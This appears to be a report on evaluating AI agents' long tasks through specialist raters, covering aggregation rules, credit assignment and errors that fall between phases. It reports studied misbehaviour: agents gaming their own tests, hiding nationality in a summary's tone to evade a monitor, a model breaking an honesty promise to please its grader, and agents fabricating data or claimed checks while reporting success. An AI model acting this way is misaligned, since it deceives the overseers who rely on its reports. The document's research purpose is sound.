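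One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation cannot show that something is absent.

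Other judges lacked context that existed elsewhere in the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. One character was a college graduate, for instance, but such clues were scattered through the text. Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities, where S is the false claim, q is a quotation and t is the full text:

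P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A careful judge who sees only q should think the claim is probably true, but would reject it after reading t, so better judges would not solve the problem. Rebuttals were limited to 200 characters, and Ought notes that 300 would sometimes have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

The method also rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may convey over a whole paragraph that a film is good without writing any single sentence that shows it. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

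The judges were not specialists, and a specialist should be better at noticing some kinds of missing evidence. An enzymologist, for example, knows that an assay needs a control run without the compound and will look for one. But the experiment was easier in one way than judging an agent's work, because two people had read each review and picked out the evidence for the judges. Nobody can do that for the specialists if nobody reads the whole trajectory.

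The LessWrong forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020) summarised Ought's experiments. The researcher Wei Dai then commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned.

### Summarising a book from its summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used divided judging to train a model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Reading a whole novel to rate one summary is slow, and they estimate that collecting data this way would have cost over 50 times as much. Instead, a program cut each book into passages, and the model, a version of GPT-3, summarised each one. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of about a dozen, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book.

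People chose the better of two summaries at each level. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries rather than the book itself. The model also received its summaries of earlier parts, which gave it some context.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books were also rated significantly lower than those of any of the separate pieces. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that build up from level to level. For example, if each of three successive summaries kept 90% of what mattered in the one before, the last would keep only 73% of the original's important content.

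For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. A model summarizing only that passage wrote that this was a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. A rater with the same passage could easily have accepted the mistake. At the next level, a rater who saw only the summaries would have been right to prefer a version that kept the proposal, since it was faithful to its input.

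Other faults came from leaving things out. A detail in a mystery may become important only at the end, and a growing resentment may show in many small moments that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The training gave the model little reason to keep such details, because it rewarded each summary for its own quality and not for the quality of the higher-level summary built from it. Likewise, an agent rewarded only for doing each phase well gains nothing by making one phase useful to the next.

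Some of these faults came from the model rather than the raters. This version of GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, so it couldn't have used the rest of the chapter even if a rater had pointed it out. Later models can read much more at once. The experiment also had no comparison group whose raters had read the books during training, so it can't show how much the raters' narrow view worsened the results. It does show that people can train a model to do a long task passably while seeing only pieces of it.

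### Two different questions about a phase

In all this work, people could often tell whether a piece was well made but had trouble telling whether it was the right piece to make. A developer who asks a specialist for a phase verdict could mean either:

- Is this phase well done, given its inputs?
- Was this the right thing to do for the goal?

The answers can differ. The Galaxy Zoo volunteers could have answered the question about quality for many of their analyses, but only an astronomer could have answered the question about the goal. The two questions look like this for the enzyme study:

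| Phase | Well done, given its inputs? | Right thing to do for the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Did it find the main papers on the enzyme? | Did it look for what the protocol would need? |
| Protocol | Will it measure the enzyme's activity reliably? | Will that measurement answer the researcher's question? |
| Code | Does it process the readings correctly? | Does it keep everything the statistics will need? |
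| Statistics | Does the curve suit the data? | Is the halving concentration the figure the researcher needs? |
| Report | Does it match the statistics? | Does it tell the researcher what they asked? |

Suppose the researcher wanted to know whether the compound would work inside living cells. A protocol that measures purified enzyme in a test tube could be flawless and still not answer that question. An enzymologist would approve the protocol if they saw nothing else, but would probably object if they also saw the researcher's request.

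### How much context each question needs

To judge whether a phase was done well, a specialist needs its instructions, its inputs and any information needed to interpret those inputs. The programmer in the enzyme study, for example, needs the units from the protocol. They may take up only one line, but whoever prepares the context has to know that the line matters.

To judge whether a phase was the right thing to do, and not only whether it was done well, the specialist needs to know the original request, what the agent knew at the time, what else it could have done, and how later phases used the result. Some of this may be outside the specialist's field. The librarian can't easily tell whether the search found what the protocol needed, but the enzymologist can. It may therefore make sense to ask each phase's specialist only whether that phase was done well, and to ask the next phase's specialist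 whether the result was usable.

Knowing the outcome can also mislead a rater. A search that found nothing may have been a sensible precaution, but a rater who knows it found nothing may mark it down as a waste of time. The developer could ask the rater to judge the agent's choice before showing them what happened next.

Context also adds reading. Suppose n specialists divide a trajectory evenly, and each also reads a share c of it as context from the other phases. Measured in full readings of the trajectory, the total is:

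total reading = 1 + n × c

If each of five specialists reads context equal to 10% of the trajectory, the total rises from 1 to 1.5. At 20%, the total is 2. If every specialist reads the whole trajectory, c is 80% and the total is 5.

A summary would be shorter, but if the agent writes it, the specialists may pick up the agent's misunderstandings, just as a rater of the higher-level summaries would have picked up the mistake about the marriage proposal. It is safer to give raters the original request and the actual inputs, and to let them open any other part of the record when something looks odd. But they will not open it if nothing looks odd, as with the film review's "kids" and "brats".

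A developer can test whether specialists get enough context by having them judge their phase twice on a sample of trajectories, first with the usual context and then after reading the whole record. If few verdicts change, the usual context is probably enough for that kind of phase. If many approvals turn into rejections, the developer can identify the missing facts that changed the raters' minds and include them from then on.

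## Combining the verdicts of several specialists

A developer who wants to rank attempts at a task, or train an agent on them, needs to combine the specialists' verdicts on each attempt into one score. The formula for doing this is called the aggregation rule. It can determine which attempt ranks first even when every specialist has had enough context and every verdict on a phase is right.

### Three rules and what they assume

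For example, two attempts at the enzyme study might each receive five phase scores between 0 and 1. Attempt A scores 0.95 on four phases and 0.40 on the fifth. Attempt B scores 0.80 on all five.

| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B | Better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| Product | 0.326 | 0.328 | Practically a tie |

Averaging the specialists' scores lets good work in one phase make up for poor work in another. This suits parts of a task that contribute separately, such as two independent literature searches.

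The minimum scores an attempt by its weakest phase, which suits tasks that one bad phase can ruin. Ought's rule of rejecting an argument if any step failed was a yes-or-no version of this. But the minimum ignores the other phases, so an attempt that scored 0.40 on all five would tie with A.

The product makes sense if each score is the probability that the phase is sound. Multiplying the scores then gives the chance that the whole chain is sound, which is about one in three for both attempts. The phases don't have to be independent, as long as each specialist estimates the chance that a phase is sound given that the earlier ones are:

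P(all sound) = P(1 sound) × P(2 sound, given 1) × P(3 sound, given 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying the specialists' scores fits the narrower question they can answer best, which is whether a phase is well done given its inputs. But many raters would use 0.80 to mean "good, with room for improvement", and multiplying five such scores gives 0.33, which makes a consistently good study look like a probable failure.

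Extra work also affects the combined score differently under each rule. If the agent in attempt B adds an easy sixth phase that scores 0.95, the mean rises to 0.825, the minimum stays at 0.80 and the product falls to 0.311. An agent can therefore raise its mean by padding the task with easy phases, or raise its product by doing less or merging two phases into one. Taking the fifth root of a product of five scores (or the sixth root for six) removes the penalty for length but again rewards padding.

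*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, illustrates how lenient averaging can be. When the researchers averaged scores for individual steps, the weakest model's score was 77% of the top model's, because it earned credit for valid steps in arguments that were wrong as a whole. On a stricter measure, the gap between the top and bottom models was about 52%. Subtracting penalties for the first error and for bad formatting brought the step scores closer to human judgments.

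If someone can also judge the final result, the phase scores can count for less. *PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among a model's solutions to a problem, keeps a solution's score below 0.3 if a checking model finds the final answer wrong and gives it at least 0.5 if the checking model finds it right. The step scores only affect the order within each group. Under this rule, the enzyme study with the wrong units would score below 0.3 despite its five approvals, but only if someone had noticed the result was wrong, because no formula can detect a fault that didn't affect any of the verdicts.

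### When a later phase depends on an earlier one

The mean, the minimum and the product all ignore which phase was weak. If A's 0.40 is for the report, rewriting the report could fix the study, but if it is for the protocol, the agent has run excellent code and statistics on bad readings.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied this problem in rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. An answer may earn points for using evidence well, for example, although the evidence is false. Their method discounts each criterion's score if a prerequisite is in doubt. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the formula is:

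adjusted score = own score × [prerequisite's score + (1 − prerequisite's score) × λ]

Here λ is the share of the credit that a criterion still earns if its prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for criteria that apply only if the prerequisite is met.

A can win or lose with the same five scores, depending on which phase gets the low one. Suppose the code, the statistics and the report in the enzyme study each depend strongly on the protocol. If A's weak phase is the protocol, the adjusted scores for those three fall from 0.95 to 0.49, and A loses with a mean of 0.57 to B's 0.72. If the weak phase is the report, A's mean is 0.82 and A wins.

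Lv and colleagues trained two small language models on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only the aggregation rule. The table gives average scores across the three kinds of task.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the criteria independently | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Give no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Discount the credit gradually | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Cancelling all the credit did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one mistaken judgment about a prerequisite then removed valid credit elsewhere. The dependencies also have to be real. When the researchers rewired them at random, the medical score fell to 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 for plain addition.

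Writing each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion, so that the judge could take it into account, achieved about half of the improvement. A specialist who sees only the statistics can't apply such a criterion because they don't know whether the protocol was sound. The developer would have to make the adjustment after collecting the verdicts. The judges in these experiments were AI models grading single answers, and nobody has run the same comparison with specialists and phases.

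### When one rater's 7 is another's 9

All of these rules assume that a score means the same thing whoever gives it. Suppose the statistician and the programmer both think the phase they reviewed is excellent. The statistician, who never scores above 7 out of 10, gives a 7, and the programmer gives a 9. If the lowest score becomes the overall score, the statistician's score will determine the result for most attempts, however good the statistics are.

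The mean is less affected by a constant difference in strictness between specialists. If the same people judge every attempt, a strict statistician lowers every attempt's mean by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But if different statisticians judge different attempts, one attempt can lose because it went to the stricter one.

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. In a panel of five, a programmer whose scores run from 1 to 10 can move the mean by 1.8 points, while a statistician who stays between 6 and 8 can move it by only 0.4. The programmer's opinion counts more than four times as much, even though nobody chose to weight code more heavily than statistics.

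One remedy is to have raters start by scoring the same anchor items, which are sample pieces of work with agreed scores. This works well among people who judge the same phase, but it can't directly link a librarian's 7 to an enzymologist's, because the librarian can't score a protocol. To link those scores, the developer needs descriptions that apply in both fields, such as "usable after minor corrections" for an 8 and "has to be redone" for a 3.

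Another remedy is to drop scores and ask each specialist which of two attempts handled the phase better. A harsh rater and a lenient one can agree on that. But we can't tell from their answers how much a better protocol matters compared with a better report. Fitting a separate reward model to each phase's comparisons does not solve this, because under the Boltzmann model the spread of the fitted scores depends on the raters' reliability as well as on real differences in quality. A phase with very consistent raters would get extra weight by accident. The two attempts also need similar inputs to the phase, because it is hard for a specialist to compare an analysis of clean readings with an analysis of noisy ones.

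Developers can also calibrate each rater individually. If 90% of the analyses that the statistician scored 7 turned out to be sound, as did 90% of the programs that the programmer scored 9, both scores become 0.90. These are probabilities, so the developer can multiply them. The drawback is that each rater must have judged many pieces of work whose quality later became known.

A simpler version subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides the result by the spread of those scores. It needs no known answers, but it assumes that all the raters received equally good work. If the agent is worse at protocols than at code, the adjusted scores won't show it, because an average protocol and an average program get the same score.

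Putting all the scores on one range does not make them comparable. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which programs check an agent's intermediate products, such as a citation, a calculation or a version of some code. The checks are weighted so that their total stays between 0 and 1, but each field has its own criteria and its own way of calculating the weights. The method adds this total to a score for the final answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a passed check establishes only the property it tested. On questions that require facts from several documents, the combined reward gave 60.2% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for a reward based on the final answer alone.

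### From phase scores to training rewards

A developer can rank finished attempts using only a total score for each. Training an agent with reinforcement learning also requires working out which of its actions deserve credit or blame, a problem known as credit assignment. Verdicts on each phase of the task should help, because they show where the work went well or badly.

Two projects from 2023 showed that people could supply such detailed feedback. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution. When this model picked the best of many solutions, 78.2% of its choices were right, and it outperformed a reward model trained only on final answers.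 People labelled each solution only up to the first mistake, so the work took about as much effort as judging the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them, so they did not test what an agent learns from such rewards.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did use their scores for reinforcement learning. Workers marked three kinds of error in long answers to questions, and each kind got its own reward model:

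- one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which scored each part of a sentence,
- one for factual errors, which scored each sentence,
- one for missing information, which scored the whole answer.

The training reward was a weighted sum of the three. Training on it produced better answers on all three counts than training on overall preferences. Workers also agreed more about each kind of error than about which of two answers was better overall, and each kind of feedback took them about six minutes per question.

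Improving an answer's score on one of the three reward models could lower its score on another. Adding detail, for instance, can supply missing information but also bring in irrelevant text. Wu and colleagues got noticeably different behaviour by changing the weights on the reward models, so choosing the weights meant deciding what a good answer is. Although the reward models were specialised, each worker marked all three kinds of error.

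### Why adding up scores can go wrong

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it, often counting later ones for less. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that this works badly with scores for individual steps. Their reward model gave high scores to steps in which the AI system thought about how to approach a mathematics problem, and low scores to mistakes in the solution. Training on the sum of these scores made the system think more and attempt solutions less, until it only thought and never solved anything.

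They replaced the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing. The table applies both rules to attempt A, assuming the protocol is its weak phase and there is no discount for later rewards. The last column shows the credit if each phase earns only its own rater's score.

| Phase | Rater's score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum | Credit from own rater only |
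|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.95 | 4.20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Protocol | 0.40 | 3.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Code | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Statistics | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Report | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The training algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, such as the rewards for other attempts, before making the behaviour more or less likely. If the reward is the sum of the phase scores, an agent can always raise it by adding phases that score well, but if it is the lowest phase score, the agent can raise it only by improving its worst phase.

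In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training collapsed almost at once when it used the sum of the step scores. Using the minimum score instead matched the results of training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. The best model, trained with step scores on every problem and checked final answers on a tenth of them, averaged 53.3% across five mathematics tests.

The minimum did not prevent every kind of cheating. The system also learned to score well by writing only one step, or none, and the researchers needed a different baseline to stop this. In some runs, the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training then collapsed within five updates. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that such problems arise because models that score steps learn from imperfect labels, and training directly on their scores rewards whatever exploits their flaws.

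Taking the minimum also wastes verdicts that the developer paid for. In attempt A, only the enzymologist's verdict affects the reward, so the agent learns nothing from the programmer, the statistician and the writer of the fifth verdict, who all approved good work.

In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep more of this information. They trained agents on long tasks such as running errands in a simulated household and shopping on a simulated website. Early in training, 96.5% of attempts failed, so a reward for success alone would have taught the agents very little. But 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts contained something useful, such as a command that worked or a new piece of information.

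Their method checks every action against three lists of criteria. The agent gains credit for finding relevant evidence and for completing part of the task, and loses credit for invalid actions. Two features make padding less profitable:

- Each list has a fixed budget of credit, divided by the number of items on it, so a long list can't outweigh a short one.
- Most of the weight goes to a second reward, which the agent earns only the first time it meets a condition. Repeating a successful search adds nothing to it.

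With the smaller of two models, this method succeeded on 92.0% of the household tasks, compared with 77.9% for a standard method that rewarded only the outcome. Counting only new achievements was too strict and lowered success to 88.3%. A language model wrote the criteria before training, and the researchers checked them against what happened in the simulation. Specialists could write similar lists for a protocol or an analysis, though checking whether an agent has chosen a suitable control is much harder than checking whether it has picked up a saucepan.

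### Whether an early phase should earn later scores

Taking the sum or the minimum of the verdicts lets a later verdict affect the credit for an earlier phase. This seems sensible, since a protocol is only useful if it leads to good data, but it also gives the agent a reason to use the early phases to make the later ones easier to pass.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, demonstrated this with an agent that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the program. A language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. The agent earned a high total reward but did poorly on hidden tests.

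Their alternative, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), rewards each step only with the scores given to that step. The overseer can still approve a step because it looks useful for later work, so the agent can learn to plan ahead. But the agent gains nothing from a plan whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee. Agents trained with MONA on the same scores as before earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

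In a second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. Agents trained with MONA did not do this.

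An agent working on the enzyme study could exploit its raters in a similar way. If the protocol earns credit from the statistician's score, the agent may learn to measure only a few widely spaced concentrations, because a curve fits a few points easily. The enzymologist might find each such protocol acceptable, and the statistician would see an excellent fit. If the protocol's credit comes only from the enzymologist's approval, the agent has no incentive to limit the measurements this way.

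Farquhar and colleagues also found that the approval must not depend on what happens later. In one version of the loan experiment, they scored a summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again hid nationality in the summary's tone. A developer who wants the statistician's opinion of a protocol should therefore ask, before the statistician sees the readings, whether the protocol's concentrations will support a precise estimate.

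MONA will not reinforce a good strategy that an agent's overseers don't understand. It also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that simply stores the expected answers to the tests. The researchers proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

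The drawback may be greater with specialists, because a narrow specialist foresees less than an overseer who knows the whole task. In the enzyme study, the programmer approves the code with the wrong units. If the code phase earns credit only from the programmer, the agent's behaviour won't be corrected even if someone later discovers that the result is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Giving the code phase some credit from the final result would correct it, but would also make cheating across phases possible again.

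### Learning to please the grader

Besides specific tricks, an agent may learn the general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This habit is hard to detect because the agent behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following its grader's wishes or those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the model further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. If the copies then behaved differently in the direction of the grader's supposed wishes, the model was following the grader.

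The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
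|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more clearly in some tests than in others. The beliefs in these tests concerned harmless matters, such as which style of quotation mark the grader preferred. When the beliefs involved a conflict between other parties, such as users and developers, the model's preferences changed little over the same period, so the growing effect was specific to the grader.

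Højmark and colleagues studied automated graders, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with human specialists. Still, a developer who trains on phase verdicts should expect the agent to learn each specialist's preferences. If the enzymologist tends to approve protocols with a long section on safety, the agent may write long safety sections even when the study doesn't need them. Splitting the feedback could make it easier for the agent to win approval this way, because each specialist's approval depends on fewer things, but it could also make it harder, because a specialist is less easily impressed by work that only looks expert. As a precaution, developers can keep some specialists out of training and use them only for testing.

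### Specialists who can only rule options out

So far, each specialist has been able to say how good a phase is, but sometimes a specialist knows only that a certain answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. A statement that rejects one option without identifying the right one is called a complementary label.

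Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, showed that a developer can estimate how often an AI system is right from one specialist's yes-or-no answer per question. Each question has K options, one of them correct, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct option, and a no rules out one option.

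For the questions where the specialist said no, let A be the system's accuracy and q the share on which the system avoided the option the specialist ruled out.

1. With probability A, the system is right. The specialist rules out only wrong options, so the system has certainly avoided the rejected one.
2. With probability 1 − A, the system has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of these, so the system avoids the rejected one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1).

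Adding the two cases gives:

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 0.90, accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 0.70. A q of 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would already give 0.75.

The correction also magnifies chance errors. With four options, an error of one percentage point in q becomes three points in the estimate. To be as precise as an estimate from full answers, this one needs more labels by a factor of:

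1 + (K − 2)/A

That is about 3.9 times as many for four options and an accuracy of 0.70, and 71 times as many for 16 options and an accuracy of 0.20.

If all the specialists are available, asking several of them about the same question is more efficient. With four options, three different rejections leave only the right answer, so each full answer needs at most three labels instead of 3.9. The method is most useful when a developer can get only one or two specialists per question.

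The estimate also depends on choosing the specialist at random. Suppose raters could pick which option to reject and always picked the most obviously wrong one. A system that made only subtle mistakes would never choose that option, so q would be 1 and the estimated accuracy would be 100%.

### How the method performed

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on existing multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and mathematics. On a set with ten options per question, the system's accuracy was 78.0% when measured against all the available answers. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0% over three runs, but with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With 300 full answers, the average was 78.3% and the standard deviation was 1.7 points.

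Combining the estimates from the two kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise one, worked better than using either alone. Across five tests, the combined estimate was off by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for the full answers alone. But it used many more labels, since each full answer came with K − 1 complementary labels.

The hardest test was to identify a company's industry, out of 16, from its financial report. On the original small dataset, the estimated accuracy was 10.8% using complementary labels alone and 19.4% using the full answers. With over six times as many reports, the estimates were 26.6% and 21.7%, respectively.

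The researchers also used complementary labels to improve AI agents. Two programs searched for better workflows (ways of organising an agent's prompts and steps) and judged each candidate with the labels. The resulting workflows outperformed hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and classifying medical abstracts.

Which score the search should use is less clear. On the science questions, one of the programs reached 47.2% accuracy with the raw q and 42.4% with the corrected estimate, but on the medical abstracts it did better with the correction (67.8% against 61.6%). Yin and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise the correction adds. But the correction is linear, so both scores rank the candidates in the same order on the same labels. The difference must come from how the program used the size of the scores, or from chance. For each program, the main comparison reports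 whichever version did better, which makes the results look somewhat stronger.

No specialist took part in any of these tests. The researchers generated the complementary labels from the known answers by rejecting wrong options at random, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would sometimes reject the right option, and their fields would overlap. Variants of the method exist for biased or mistaken labels, but Yin and colleagues did not test them here.

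All the tasks were also multiple choice, but a long agent task rarely comes with a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that developers could turn some open problems into multiple-choice ones. For example, when a large software product fails, the engineers responsible for each component could say whether the bug is in their part. Yin and colleagues did not test this example.

The same idea could help locate a fault in an agent's work, with each specialist clearing their own phase. This works only if exactly one phase is at fault. In the enzyme study with the wrong units, all five specialists would clear their phases because the fault lies between the protocol and the code. The developer could add "between two phases" as an option, but would then need someone competent to rule it out.

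## Errors that no phase rater can see

In the enzyme study with the wrong units, five competent specialists approve five sound phases, but the result is wrong by a factor of a thousand. More skilled specialists would approve them too. Combining the scores differently would not help either, because the fault does not affect any of them.

### Why no formula can find the unit error

The protocol can record concentrations in micromolar or nanomolar, and the code can read them as either. That gives four versions of the study, identical except for the units:

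| Protocol | Code | Protocol's score | Code's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micromolar | Micromolar | 0.9 | 0.9 | Right |
| Nanomolar | Nanomolar | 0.9 | 0.9 | Right |
| Micromolar | Nanomolar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,000 times too low |
| Nanomolar | Micromolar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,000 times too high |

An enzymologist who sees only the protocol and a programmer who sees only the code have no reason to mark down either unit. Each of the other three specialists also gives all four versions the same score. The four versions therefore get the same total under any aggregation rule, although two are right and two are wrong.

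The specialists may, however, prefer one unit to the other. Suppose both find micromolar tidier and give it 0.9, but give nanomolar 0.8. Averaged over these two phases, the right study in micromolar scores 0.90, the right study in nanomolar scores 0.80, and both wrong studies score 0.85, higher than the right study in nanomolar. If the programmer prefers nanomolar instead, a wrong study scores highest.

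Under any rule in which a higher phase score never lowers the total, some wrong version scores at least as well as some right one. If the two specialists prefer different units, the version they both like best mixes units and is therefore wrong. If they prefer the same unit, the version that uses the other unit throughout is right, but switching one of its phases to the preferred unit makes it wrong without lowering its total.

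Phase scores can rank work correctly only if the quality of the work is separable. Quality is separable if, for any two versions of a phase, one is at least as good as the other no matter what the rest of the phases contain. It is usually separable for two independent literature searches, because a more thorough search on the enzyme is better however the search on similar compounds went. It is not separable in the enzyme study, because code that reads concentrations as nanomolar is better if the protocol uses nanomolar and worse if it uses micromolar.

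The argument assumes that each specialist knows only their own phase. A programmer who knows which unit the protocol uses can reject the mismatch, but is then judging the two phases together. A project rule that all concentrations must be in micromolar would also work, because a rater could then fault nanomolar code without seeing the protocol. But someone has to foresee that the unit matters, and then check that the agent followed the rule.

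### Six kinds of cross-phase error

Errors can fall between phases in several ways. These are invented examples from the enzyme study:

| Kind of error | Example | What someone has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch at a handoff | The code reads micromolar as nanomolar | Protocol and code |
| Early error carried forward | The search describes the enzyme from the wrong species, and the protocol is designed for that one | Search and request |
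| Sound phase, wrong goal | The study measures how strongly the compound inhibits the enzyme, but the researcher asked whether the effect is reversible | Protocol and request |
| Missing phase | The agent never checks that the compound dissolves at the highest concentration | The whole record and a list of what such a study needs |
| Conclusion too strong | The report calls the compound selective, but the protocol tested only one enzyme | Report and protocol |
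| Small deviations that add up | Each phase pushes the result up by 3%, which makes it 16% too high | All five phases |

Real agents have made errors of most of these kinds. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a valid method should score at most about 80% or 70%. In three of 20 runs, one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100%. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. A programmer could find that the code ran properly, and a reader could find the paper clear, but to discover the problem someone had to compare the data the system received with the data it used.

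An early error can pass through several sound phases. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied agents that operate a simulated desktop computer. One agent had to find every recurring charge in a bank account, write a memo listing the most expensive ones, and post an update about them on a networking site. It went wrong as follows:

1. At step 4, it reached a page listing seven automatic payments but opened none of them.
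2. At step 14, after looking only at the account's investments, it decided it had finished with the bank.
3. At step 32, it wrote a memo about four subscriptions, with prices, that it had made up.
4. At step 63, it copied the list into a post, which it published at the next step.

Someone judging only the memo would see a plausible list, and someone judging only the post could confirm that it matched the memo. In another run, an agent had to find a wage on the most recent tax return from an earlier year. The 2024 and 2023 returns were both on the screen, and the agent opened the 2023 return. Opening a return was the right kind of action, so a rater can find the mistake only by comparing the agent's choice with the request.

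A specialist rating the first phase can sometimes catch such an error. If that person misses it, the specialists rating later phases have no reason to object, because they judge each phase given the inputs it received. The wrongly recorded hotel price described earlier got through later budget checks in much the same way.

An agent can also do good work towards the wrong goal. One agent that Hu and colleagues studied had to create five events in a shared calendar and invite people to them. It created all five in the computer's private calendar, where nobody else could see them.

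Missing phases are a particular problem for split feedback, because no rater is assigned to judge work that was never done. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to reorder a user's usual restaurant meal. It never opened the list of past orders, but picked some dishes and called them the usual order. The agent still scored 0.83 out of 1 on the task's checklist, because it had found the restaurant and filled the basket.

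The agent with the made-up subscriptions also stated in its post that it had checked a betting site that it had not yet opened. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives AI judges a checklist for reviewing an agent's record, and one item is to look for claims of checking or research with no matching activity. A rater who sees only the final text can't compare its claims with the agent's activity.

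### When conclusions go beyond the evidence

The clearest figures on overstated conclusions come from *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an AI system that combines literature searches with data analysis. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports. They found 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together.

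These percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations, of which 11 were accurate. The gap in accuracy between interpretations and the other statements is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Mitchener and colleagues think the system confused statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noted that it tended to make claims that were too strong. Interpretations are also harder to verify than calculations, so some of the verdicts on them may be mistaken.

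A librarian checking the sources and a statistician checking the calculations would have found most of the material sound. The weakest statements were the ones that depended on both a source and a calculation.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found a similar problem in AI-written reviews of research on a plume of air linked to summer storms in Europe. When asked about points of agreement in the literature, all three tools answered with more confidence than the articles justified, and one claimed there was "absolute consensus".

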